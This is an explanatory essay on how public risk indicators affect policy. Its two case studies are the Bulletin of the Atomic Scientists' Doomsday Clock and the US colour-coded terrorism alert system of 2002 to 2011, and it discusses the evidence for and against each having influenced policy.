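# Public risk indicators and their effect on policy

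## What is a public risk indicator, and how could one change policy?

A public risk indicator is a published number, level, rank or symbol that summarises how great a danger is or how well someone is managing it. Governments, international bodies, scientists, magazines and campaign groups publish them. Ratings of how safe it is to lend to a government go back to the 1930s, but most indicators are recent. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) cites a count of 178 indexes that rate countries on subjects such as corruption and happiness, and dates the vast majority of those in use to after 1990.

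People who publish an indicator generally hope to change the behaviour of a government, agency or company (the target). Usually they want a policy change, meaning a law, rule, budget, enforcement action or official decision that would not otherwise have happened, or not as soon. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence is in judging what would have happened without the indicator.

Indicators come in four kinds. The first is a symbolic clock, which a panel of experts sets by judgement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, moves the hands of its Doomsday Clock towards or away from midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. The second is a measured reading from an instrument or a count, such as the fine-particle readings from air monitors on US embassies. The third is an alert level on an official scale of current danger. The best-known example is the five-colour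 terrorism scale, from green to red, that the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Terrorism Threats to Improve Public Safety* describes. The fourth is a rating or ranking of those responsible for a risk. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking belongs here, although it compared the burden of business regulation, which is not a danger in the ordinary sense.

These differences affect how an indicator could change policy. A ranking can embarrass those it names, whereas a clock or a particle count names nobody. Anyone with a second instrument can check a particle count, but no instrument measures the Doomsday Clock's distance to midnight. A government that raises an alert level is often announcing a danger that it is responsible for reducing, so the publisher is also a target of the warning. The presidential directive behind the US colour-coded alerts also called for agencies, companies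 and individuals to take protective measures at each level. That comes close to a trigger, a reading at which a pre-agreed action or payment follows without a new decision.

### From publication to less danger

For a new reading of an indicator to make anyone safer through policy, people have to notice it and believe it, and some of them have to put pressure on the target. The target then has to decide to act and follow through, and that action has to reduce the danger.

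An indicator's reading can fail to affect policy at any step. Politicians receive facts all day from agencies, lobbyists and reporters rather than searching for them carefully, and most of those facts have no effect. People may also stop believing warnings. *Targeted transparency in the information age*, the closing chapter of a book on disclosure policy, says that city dwellers who learn to disregard government alerts may also disregard an accurate one. A legislature can also pass a law that nobody enforces.

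The last step, achieving the intended result, is the easiest to forget. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes disclosure that has effects, which changes behaviour, from disclosure that is effective, which also achieves its purpose. If a nutrition label is meant to prevent heart disease and a shopper responds by switching to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect but has not been effective. Similarly, a risk indicator has an effect but is not effective if a ministry responds to a bad reading with a visible but useless measure.

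Public pressure means concern, protest, complaints, press coverage or voting intentions directed at the target, whether or not it responds. When people say that an indicator produced "only public pressure", they mean that the chain stopped after the third step, when people had noticed the indicator, believed it and complained, but the target made no decision. This differs from an indicator that nobody read and from one that led to a law that failed.

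Not every successful case goes through all six steps. An official may read the number and act on it without being pressured. People who stay indoors on a smoggy day reduce their own exposure even if the target does nothing.

### Learning something, or knowing that others know

There are two ways for an indicator to move a target. The information effect is a change in behaviour because the target learned something it did not know. The publicity effect is a change in behaviour because the target knows that others can see the information. A toy rule, made up for the purpose and with invented numbers, shows how they differ. An official acts when

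pL + S > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss that acting would avert, S the political cost of doing nothing, and C the cost of acting. The units are whatever the official cares about.

Suppose C = 10, L = 150 and p = 0.04, and nobody is watching, so S = 0. The left side is 0.04 × 150 = 6, which is less than 10, so the official does nothing. The information effect occurs if a new monitor shows the official that the probability is really 0.08. The left side becomes 12, and the official acts. The publicity effect occurs if the official already knew that p was 0.04 and newspapers publish the figure. If voters' anger at inaction raises S to 5, the left side becomes 6 + 5 = 11, and the official acts without having learned anything.

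Even this crude rule has several implications. An indicator that confirms what the target already believed has no information effect, however accurate it is, and many targets see the data before the public does. Information can also discourage action. If an official had assumed 0.08 and then reads 0.04, the value falls from 12 to 6 and the official no longer acts. Pressure can also be too weak to change policy. If S is 3, the sum is 9, and no policy follows even though protests happen and the official feels them.

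The publicity effect is weaker than the information effect in one respect: an official who acts because S is high may be content with anything that quietens the critics, whereas one who acts because p is high wants p to come down. Say S is 5 again. Acting properly brings the official 11 and costs 10, a net gain of 1. If a press conference would cost 2 and reduce S to 0, the net gain would be 3, so the official holds the press conference and the danger remains. Another way to quieten critics is gaming, which means improving the reading without reducing the danger it stands for.

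The rule leaves out a lot, and officials don't actually do this calculation. L is the loss as they judge it, so damage abroad or after the next election may add little to it. C isn't fixed, since allies of a reform can lower it.

### Five routes to the official

The simplest route is for officials to learn from the indicator, which changes p. Most political scientists who study indicators are more interested in the other routes.

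One of those works on S through voters and the press. Kelley and Simmons describe how a bad rating can lead campaign groups and businesses to demand attention from politicians and make it harder for them not to respond. Their example is the Trafficking in Persons Report, in which the US State Department has graded other governments every year since 2001 on their efforts against human trafficking. When Honduras got a middling grade in 2004, the newspaper El Heraldo called on its own government to do better, partly because US cooperation was at stake and partly because it saw a legal and moral duty.

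Investors and other third parties can apply pressure that an indicator's publisher could not. Credit rating agencies control little money, yet a downgrade can lead investors to quickly sell a country's bonds or currency. Some third parties write other people's indicators into their own rules. When Kelley and Simmons wrote, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, was using 17 indicators from outside bodies and aided only countries that scored above the median. In these cases S is hardly "political" any more, though a finance minister will still feel it.

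Officials also guard their own reputations, even without a public outcry. A minister who respects the rater, or who has to meet better-rated colleagues, may want the policy fixed before the next round of grades. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, a study of the Doing Business index, add that some of the index's component scores are specific enough to show which regulators' work was rated poorly.

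Their study also covers reformers inside government. A leader who already wants a reform can use an outside verdict to win allies, embarrass obstructive officials and get past monopolies that fear competition. In the toy rule this lowers C. If the ranking brings enough allies to cut the cost of acting from 10 to 5, the original 6 is enough, even though nobody learned anything or protested. The indicator made the reform possible, but the leader already wanted it, so whether the indicator deserves credit is a matter of judgment. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, quotes the political scientist Thomas Birkland as saying that interest groups, agencies and campaigners use the numbers "to advance their preferred policy ideas". Changes in the figures that nobody can use this way often go unnoticed.

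### When theorists expect an effect, and when they expect nothing

Four bodies of theory are relevant to how a public risk indicator could change policy. None was developed to explain these indicators as a class, and each fits some of the four kinds of indicator better than others.

John Kingdon's work on how issues gain attention began with a 1984 book about the US government's agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his work to an older idea that problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams: problems that people recognise, policies that specialists have ready, and the political mood. When someone joins the three, a "policy window" opens and change becomes possible. Indicators belong to the problem stream, along with feedback on existing programmes and focusing events, which are sudden, visible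 events, such as accidents, that put an issue on the political agenda.

Kingdon expected little from indicators alone. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that problems "need a little push" before people in government attend to them. The push may be a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience or "a powerful symbol that catches on". In Kingdon's scheme, a particle count is an indicator, while the Doomsday Clock would be more like a push. Even when an indicator changes, he expects nothing to happen if no solution is ready, the politics are unfavourable, or nobody will spend time joining the streams of problems, solutions and politics.

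DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, tested this on US policy towards pandemic influenza and Ebola, where the indicator is the number of cases. Fast-rising counts almost always won attention. The 2014 Ebola epidemic, more than 15 times larger than all earlier outbreaks combined, immediately reached the policy agenda, but it produced few new national laws because there was no time to prepare any. Slowly rising counts, such as those in the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s, were mostly ignored. When a slow rise did win attention, new laws were more likely to follow. Small outbreaks of avian influenza in Southeast Asia between 2004 and 2007 gave campaigners time to draft proposals and find allies, and Congress passed several preparedness laws. DeLeo concluded that numbers matter only if organised interests are ready to fight over them. The study covers only a few diseases in one country.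 He also points out that people rarely dispute case counts the way they dispute measures of the economy or the climate, so contested indicators may well have less influence.

The line between an indicator and an event is also blurry. DeLeo and colleagues observe that a count that rises fast enough shocks people much as an explosion does. They add that attention does not guarantee policy change: school shootings in the US dominate the agenda but seldom change policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

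Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to spend little effort checking on the agencies it had created. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), they contrasted "police patrols", in which legislators go looking for trouble, with "fire alarms", in which they set up procedures that let affected groups complain, and then wait. Waiting takes less effort, and it need not mean that Congress has given up control. Bawn explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that an agency that expects complaints will stray less, so the threat alone can provide some control.

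A public risk indicator can serve as an alarm in this sense, or more exactly can help people decide to raise one. The prediction is that legislators who ignored a danger for years will take it up once a group they care about complains, and will otherwise do nothing. Bawn notes that fire alarms are by definition groups that the agency's decisions affect, and few such groups exist for dangers to people who are scattered, poor, foreign or not yet born. A clock or a dashboard may partly fill that gap, since it needs no victim to start it, but it also lacks the constituent whose vote makes a legislator listen. Even when a group does complain, legislators may not act. Hall and Miler (2008) complained that scholars had studied the procedures at length but knew far less about when individual legislators choose to step in.

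Archon Fung, David Weil, Mary Graham and Elena Fagotto study how ordinary people use the information that laws force companies and public bodies to disclose. In their "action cycle", a disclosure rule produces new information, users interpret it and act on it, and the disclosing organisation then interprets the users' actions and responds. They expect this to work only when the information fits into the habits of both users and the organisation. Users must find the information valuable and understandable, and must receive it when and where they make their choices. The organisation must notice the users' response, care about it and be able to react.

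In 1997, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades of A, B or C in the window. Customers moved towards restaurants with better grades, kitchens got cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Disclosure did little about medical errors, which by a 1999 estimate killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year in hospitals. Several states required hospitals to disclose mistakes, but patients still chose hospitals by asking their doctor and family, and often had no choice. Labels on hazardous substances at work did little for a similar reason, since most workers could neither leave their jobs nor change their conditions.

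Many risk indicators look weak by this standard. A resident who reads that the air is bad or that the Doomsday Clock has moved closer to midnight cannot simply switch to an alternative, as a diner can switch restaurants. The nearest equivalent is voting, but elections happen only every few years and cover many issues at once. A symbolic clock falls outside the theory altogether, because Fung and colleagues count a rating as transparency only if users can see the facts behind it.

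Kelley and Simmons study pressure between governments. They define an indicator as something that ranks or rates several parties against one another, so their definition covers the World Bank's rankings but not the Doomsday Clock. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019), they argue that repeated comparison puts pressure on governments because they worry about their own and their country's reputation. They expect the strongest effect when the rater is highly regarded, the subject carries moral weight, and a bright line, such as a watch list, separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. A government's first fall below that line should affect it most.

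They expect ratings to have little effect when the rater lacks credibility. They suggest that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries a weight that the same index from Russia would not. Ratings extend existing power and standing, and "do not create power out of thin air". The theory is therefore awkward to apply to small organisations that grade large ones. In the trafficking case the rater was the United States, and from 2004 the grades were linked to US aid, although waivers meant that sanctions rarely followed.

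### Why influence is hard to prove

An indicator and a policy can change together because the same event caused both. If an attack takes place, the alert level goes up and the legislature passes a security law, so the two will be correlated even if the alert level had no effect on the law. In terms of the toy rule, a real event raised p from 0.04 to 0.08, and the official heard about it in a morning briefing. The public number changed the same week but did not contribute to the decision.

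Causation can also run backwards. A country's rank may improve because it reformed, or a rater may single out governments that were about to change anyway. Kelley and Simmons checked what got a country into the US trafficking report and found that it was mostly the scale of the problem and the availability of information. Governments that received the worst grades tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made new laws less likely. But they were also more likely to have ratified the UN's trafficking protocol and tended to have more campaign groups, which should have made new laws more likely, so the study had to adjust for both. In at least one case, the United States apparently put a country, Jordan, on the watch list to speed up a law that had long been in the works. Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of this, but they say their statistics cannot settle causation.

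Even when a risk indicator influences policy through public concern, it is not obvious whether politicians are following the public or leading it. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Who Leads?* that politicians and voters care about the same issues, which would be true in either case. To try to distinguish the two, they used the fine-grained timing of Twitter messages by members of Congress and the public.

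Other errors hide real influence. The targets of an indicator often act before it is published. Fung and colleagues report that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases came out. A comparison of the years before and after publication would count part of that response in the baseline. Searching speeches for mentions of an indicator doesn't help much either, because officials cite numbers to support things they had already decided, and an official embarrassed by a number has good reason not to mention it.

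Better evidence comes from cases in which publication changed but the danger did not, or in which some places got the indicator and similar places did not. Researchers then often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places that received something with the change in places that did not. It works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can also run experiments. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons varied the ranking information they showed to professional investors, because earlier studies could not separate the effect of a country's real business conditions from the effect of its rank. Difference-in-differences suits air monitors and country ratings, which reach some places before others. It does not suit a symbolic clock, because everybody can see the clock at the same moment and no group without it is left for comparison.

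## Has the Doomsday Clock changed any policy?

The Doomsday Clock has no comparison group, so evidence of its influence has to come from tracing who noticed a new setting, who believed it, who raised it with people in power, and what those people did next.

### Who moves the hand

Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 and put the Clock on its cover in 1947. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, drew the hand at seven minutes to midnight partly because it looked good to her. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* says that the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided whether to move the hand until he died in 1973. He talked to scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his reasons in the magazine. Today a board of 18 experts decides by consensus. It meets twice a year, consults a second board that includes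 eight Nobel laureates, and announces the time in late January.

The board has no formula for setting the clock. Warmflash, in *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality*, calls the setting "purely a judgment call by very smart people". Until 2007 the board judged the danger of nuclear war. That year the Bulletin added climate change and moved the hand from seven to five minutes to midnight. It now also considers biological threats, AI and other new technologies.

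The clock was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty reducing their long-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed. It stood at two minutes in 1953, after both countries had tested hydrogen bombs, and again in 2018. In January 2025 it was at 89 seconds, and on 27 January 2026 the board moved it to 85, the closest ever, where it remained in the autumn.

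The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons for the setting. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire, and three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025. Carbon dioxide had reached a record level. Scientists had warned that "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, could spread without natural controls. The board also worried that AI could spread disinformation and help people design new pathogens, that the American, Russian and Chinese militaries were adopting it, and that the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety.

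Almost all the information behind the Clock's setting was already public, and a president with an intelligence service will learn little from it, so the setting is unlikely to change policy by informing leaders. The Bulletin expects the pressure to come from the public. "Leaders react when citizens insist they do so," it wrote in its 2018 report, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Rewinding the Doomsday Clock* (2018). The 2026 statement ends with a similar appeal to citizens.

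### Do people notice it and believe it?

The Clock gets into the news. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists coverage of its 2023 announcement in the New York Times, the Washington Post, NPR, Forbes and Newsweek. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Joseph Cirincione, a former congressional staffer with a long career in arms control, calls it probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, says in the same article that traffic to its website is up, but she gives no figures. The list of outlets doesn't show how many people read past the headline or still cared a week later.

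Some people who notice the Clock don't know what to make of it. *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a post on the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls the latest announcement a flop and says that people in the writer's social media feed either mocked it or did not know what it meant. The post also says that the Clock came closest to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the hand did not move during the crisis. If someone who writes about the Clock can get that wrong, casual readers probably have only a vague sense that things are bad.

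There is one poll question on public belief in the Clock, and it is a poor test. On 26 January 2018, the day after the Bulletin moved the hand from two and a half minutes to midnight to two, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 US adults what effect they thought the move would have on political figures around the world. Opinion split four ways, and no answer drew more than 36 percent. YouGov first told people that the hand had moved and why, so the result cannot show how many already knew. The question also asked how politicians would react, which does not show how seriously people took the Clock themselves. Someone who took it very seriously could still have predicted that politicians would ignore it.

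### Who cites it, and what happened next

Officials do cite the Clock. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, began a speech to the General Assembly in February 2023 by saying that it stood at 90 seconds to midnight, according to the UN Sustainable Development Group's *‘Act decisively before it is too late’, Guterres warns countries* (2023). He called it "a global alarm clock". The figure came up again that October in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) reports that a former secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, praised the Clock as a global benchmark in September 2026. But secretaries-general do not control nuclear weapons, and the UN was calling for nuclear disarmament before the Clock existed.

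Members of the US Congress have a more direct role in policy decisions. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, told the House of Representatives that the Clock was at 90 seconds to midnight and said, "We should heed its warning". He wanted talks with Russia and China to reduce nuclear stockpiles.

The most direct link between a Clock setting and a proposed policy is H.Res. 77, a 2023 House resolution. It urged the United States to negotiate reductions in nuclear weapons, give up the option of using them first, end the president's sole authority to launch them, take them off hair-trigger alert and cancel their replacement with new models. Rehumanize International (2023), a campaign group, says the resolution came partly in response to the 90-second setting.

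A resolution of this kind is nonbinding, yet it made no progress. Supporters introduced a new version, H.Res. 317, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists its last action as a referral to two committees on 9 April 2025. That July, according to the Congressional Record (2025), a supporter told the House that its committees were moving in the wrong direction. The Appropriations Committee had just approved a bill that would cut $412 million from the budget for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

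The supporter also named five senators who had introduced their own version, four Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them. In February, Wasserman (2026) wrote *Doomsday Clock is a Call to Action* for the Connecticut branch of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The article cited the new 85-second setting in asking the state's two senators to sign on to the Senate resolution.

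The Doomsday Clock is close to what Kingdon meant by a symbol that gives a problem a push. Every January it gives people who already want arms control a reason to write to a senator, but it has not brought them the votes. The Bulletin itself said that after its 2025 warning, Russia, China, the United States and others had become more aggressive "rather than heed this warning". The cuts might have been deeper and the rhetoric worse without the Clock, but nobody has produced a case where an official changed a decision because of it.

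### Treaties move the hand

Comparing the Clock's settings with the history of arms control would show a strong relationship, but this would be little evidence that the Clock affects policy, because the board moves the hand in response to treaties. In 1963 the Clock moved back after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1991 it moved to 17 minutes to midnight after the United States and the Soviet Union signed START.

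Warmflash credits the 1963 treaty to the Cuban missile crisis the year before. On this account, a terrifying event led to a policy change even though the Clock's hand had not moved in response to it.

The early 1980s are harder to interpret because this time the alarming settings came before the agreements. The Bulletin set the clock to four minutes to midnight in 1981 and to three in 1984. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Geneva in November 1985 and at Reykjavík in October 1986. The Reykjavík talks collapsed over Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, but a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987, and START in 1991.

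The nuclear freeze campaign was also growing in those years. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together. In June 1982 around a million people demonstrated in New York, and in 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution, which is further than H.Res. 77 got forty years later. The move to three minutes cannot have caused either event because it came after both. The 1981 move might have helped the campaign a little, but it is at least as likely that the board and the marchers were reacting to the same things, such as new missiles and the breakdown of relations between Washington and Moscow.

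Accounts of the arms talks credit causes other than the Clock. Common Dreams' *Remembering the Missed Opportunity of Reykjavík as Nuclear Doomsday Looms* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of disarmament, credits the summits and mentions the Clock only to show how dangerous the period was. The Spectator credits Reagan's military build-up, which it says gave him the advantage he needed to negotiate. Historians still argue about how to divide the credit among Gorbachev, the Soviet economy, Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and the peace movements. Of these, the Clock could plausibly have contributed only to the peace movements in the West. Hot Air's *Retire the doomsday clock* (2016), a hostile piece, argues that even setting the Clock to one nanosecond before midnight would have left the Soviet Union in place. That is a fair point about the publicity effect, which depends on pressure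 from voters or a free press, because Soviet leaders faced neither for most of the Cold War.

### Clock settings and death rates

In 2025 Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared Clock settings with US data on deaths and mental health and published the results in the Bulletin itself. When the hand was closer to midnight, death rates were higher for Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidental injury and disorders related to alcohol and drugs, and lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

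Sinclair called the study a first step, and the two researchers suggested the Clock might be a rough gauge of social conditions that affect health. The press was less careful. In *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, Smaglik mentioned that correlation is not causation but also said the study showed "existential stress may play a role" in health.

A correlation between the Clock and suicides can't show that the Clock caused them, because the Clock has moved mostly in one direction since 1991. The ten settings that the Bulletin announced from 1991 to 2018 have a correlation of about −0.95 with the calendar year, where −1 would be a perfectly steady move towards midnight. Anything else that rose or fell fairly steadily over the same decades will therefore correlate strongly with the Clock, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear war. Attributing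 the extra suicides to the Clock on this basis would also mean crediting it with preventing cancer. Other causes of death changed for unrelated reasons, with deaths from Alzheimer's rising as the population aged and doctors recorded the disease more often, and deaths from HIV falling because of better drugs.

A better study would test whether deaths changed suddenly after an announcement, compared with the weeks before it. Even then, it would be hard to separate fear of the Clock from fear of whatever had led the board to move it. A link to people's health would also not show whether the Clock had affected policy.

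### The critics and the Bulletin's reply

Most critics start by objecting that the Clock doesn't measure any quantity. Lawyers, Guns & Money asks what a four-second change means on a base of 89 seconds, and New Statesman (2023) asks where the formal method and peer review are. The lack of measurement also matters for the Clock's influence on policy. The 2026 statement recommends actions such as new US–Russian talks on limiting arsenals, but no government can know how far a treaty would move the hand back. Warmflash points out that a climate agreement helped to move the hand back in 2010, but that the hand moved forward in 2015 despite a major US–Chinese deal to reduce emissions.

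The clock also has little room left to move. It stands at 85 seconds to midnight, a twelfth of its widest setting of 17 minutes. Its steps have shrunk as a result, from two minutes in 2007 to 30 seconds in 2018 and four seconds in 2026. Cirincione believes that the world is seconds from catastrophe, but he worries that the clock loses its power so close to midnight. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argues that constant, intense alarm may dull people's sense of risk, a problem that official alert levels share.

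Lawrence Krauss, a physicist and former member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, wants to retire the Clock because it now combines different kinds of hazard. The Spectator quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons could end civilisation in a day, whereas greenhouse gases could not. Midnight is a better image for a war than for a slow rise in temperature. Rachel Bronson, a former head of the Bulletin, concedes that "before and after midnight" is harder to define for the climate, but she defends the image because the climate has tipping points that may be irreversible.

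Conservative critics see the Clock as a political project. The Spectator complains that the hand did not move in Barack Obama's last year as president, when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons. That example is weak, since the Bulletin moved the hand forward 30 seconds on 26 January 2017, days after Obama left office. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) says that the Clock now "signals alignment". The 2026 statement, in which the Bulletin asks Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy", gives this claim some support. Cirincione complains instead that the Bulletin avoids discussing the president's mental fitness because it is too anxious to look non-partisan. Whether or not these critics are right, a symbol that Republicans regard as Democratic will put little pressure on a Republican government. Kelley and Simmons made the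 same point about ratings, which work only if the target respects the rater.

The Bulletin answers much of this criticism by saying that the Clock is a metaphor. Bell says that it assesses present conditions and does not predict the future, and Robert Rosner, a former chair of the board, compares it to a canary in a coal mine. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for error bars on 85 seconds. This answers the complaint about measurement fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about results, because the Bulletin also describes the Clock as a call to action, and the action it asks for has mostly not happened.

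Bell makes a better argument when she asks whether a panel of scientists reading out a statement on existential risk would get the same worldwide attention without the Clock. It probably wouldn't. Researchers could test this by giving one group the 2026 statement with the Clock and another group the same text without it, then comparing how many people in each group remember it a month later and how many have written to a legislator.

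## How does a public alert level lose its credibility?

Unlike the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a government that publishes an alert level has secret intelligence and can order its own staff to respond. Even so, the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 lost most of their influence on cities, companies and the public within about three years.

### Five colours and no plan

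In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government issued several broad warnings about further attacks, and people complained that they were too general to use. Tom Ridge, who ran the new White House Office of Homeland Security, responded by announcing the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002. Its five levels were green (low risk of attack), blue, yellow, orange and red (severe risk).

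The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists the measures that federal agencies had to take. At yellow alert they increased surveillance of critical locations, at orange they restricted buildings to essential staff, and at red they closed them. States, cities and companies got the same list as a recommendation, with no measures specific to police forces or power plants.

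Officials chose a level by considering how credible, specific and imminent a threat was and how severe its consequences might be. They never published the thresholds for orange, although a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its own levels. The colours also combined the probability of an attack with its severity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophic one.

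The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen interviewed officials for *Color Bind* (2007), a study of why the system failed. They found that its designers had a sensible plan, in which agencies and local officials would have twelve months to say what they would do at each level, and the White House would then choose the level that produced the actions it wanted. But the agencies had more urgent work and never wrote the protocols, so nobody knew what an orange or red alert would set in motion. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure which agency should do what at red. One state planned to guard its bankruptcy courts, on the theory that a red alert would hurt the economy and lead to foreclosures, and that angry farmers might then attack the courts.

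Official notice of a change was also slow to reach local police. The police chief of Portland, Maine, told the Senate in 2003 that he learned about new alert levels from CNN, eight hours before the state notified him.

### Eight orange alerts

The level never fell below yellow. It had gone up to orange eight times by mid-2007, according to Shapiro and Cohen, and none of those alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. It reached red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after the discovery of a plot to bomb airliners.

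Most of the alerts came with little detail. In May 2003 the Department of Homeland Security, which Ridge by then headed, listed possible al-Qaeda targets, including nuclear plants, dams, fuel depots, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks. Its suggestions for businesses included getting caller ID. During one holiday season, officials raised the level but told people to travel as usual, and people wondered why a serious threat called for no change in behaviour.

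The administration also moved the level for reasons other than danger. In February 2003, it lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. That September, the department adopted a stricter internal rule that it would raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for public transport even though the new secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later, he lowered it because there were no specific threats.

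State and local officials responded less with each alert. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert and then stayed at yellow. Extra shifts cost money, and the federal government repaid only some cities and agencies, and only in part. New Jersey's leaders had threatened to close the state's borders if the level went to red, but the state's 2004–05 security report mentions the alert system only once, in passing.

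In polls from 2003, 73 percent of Americans could name the current colour and 57 percent thought the system gave useful information, but only 9 percent said they had changed their daily routine because of it. By August 2006 the press had lost interest as well. In the five days after the move to red, New York City's five main newspapers ran 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", but only six mentioned the colours.

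### Persuading people who do not have to obey

Shapiro and Cohen trace the failure to the federal government's inability to order states, cities and private firms to take protective measures. It has to use alerts to persuade them that protection is worth the cost. In the toy rule's terms, a city pays for extra police only if pL is more than C.

France did not have this problem because its alert colours referred to a security plan that the national government then carried out, for example by sending more gendarmes to railway stations.

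Washington can raise a city's estimate of the probability of an attack by sharing its intelligence or by being so trusted that its word is enough. Sharing intelligence can expose sources, and any city that hears nothing specific may conclude that it is safe and relax. Shapiro and Cohen therefore consider trust the better method, but the alert system's designers assumed that the public would trust the country's leaders and included no way to recover that trust after losing it. Shapiro and Cohen wanted the department to negotiate the measures for each level in advance with those who would have to carry them out.

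By the 2004 presidential campaign, the public had lost much of its trust in the alert system. On 1 August the Department of Homeland Security raised the level to orange for financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. This was the most specific alert so far, yet Howard Dean, who had run for the Democratic nomination, said the same day that the president played terrorism as a "trump card" whenever he had bad news. That month 38 percent of likely voters believed the administration might use alerts for political reasons. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to abolish the system.

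Ridge added to the suspicion after he left office. In 2005 he said that others in government had at times been "really aggressive" about raising the level, and that his department had answered, "For that?"

### A warning can help the government that issues it

Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, tested whether terror warnings made the president more popular. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval*, he compared the warnings reported by the Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls on George W. Bush. The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reports 26 warnings and 131 polls. After Willer controlled for the economy and other events that usually affect approval, Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose,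 even though the warnings were about terrorism.

A rise of 2.75 points is about the margin of error of a single poll, so Willer could detect it only by pooling many polls. He could not measure how long the rise lasted. His 26 warnings included any federal report of an increased threat, not only colour changes, though Shapiro and Cohen cite a similar rise of about 3 points after increases in the colour level. The study also covers only one president in an unusual period, when his approval had risen from 51 to 86 percent within five days of 11 September. The hardest problem is that officials do not issue warnings at random. Frightening news from abroad could both prompt a warning and make people rally to the president, so the warning itself might have added nothing to his approval.

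Other research from those years is divided on whether terrorism warnings helped Bush politically. Mother Jones' *Study* (2006) describes work at Columbia University which found that his approval rose after his public statements about terrorism, and that the three main television networks always led with increases in the alert level but gave decreases far less attention. Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009) summarises experiments by the political scientists Merolla and Zechmeister, in which people who had the threat of terrorism in mind blamed Bush less for policy failures, including lapses in homeland security. But national and Michigan surveys from 2001 to 2004 suggest that orange alerts made people more worried about another attack without affecting approval of the president.

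Any boost was probably small and short, and it would not prove that anyone raised the level to get it. But even a small boost matters for the theory of public pressure, under which an indicator that shows danger should raise S, the political damage from doing nothing. When the government that publishes the indicator is also in charge of reducing the danger, a bad reading may lower S instead, because frightened voters give their leaders more credit and less blame. Those voters have no reason to demand better protection at airports or chemical plants. Voters who dislike the government have grounds to doubt the next alert.

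### How an alarm stops carrying information

Even an administration with no interest in the polls would have had trouble with the colour-coded alerts. Officials face severe blame if they fail to warn of an attack, while a needless warning does them little harm. This gives them an incentive to warn too often, which can make the alerts less credible.

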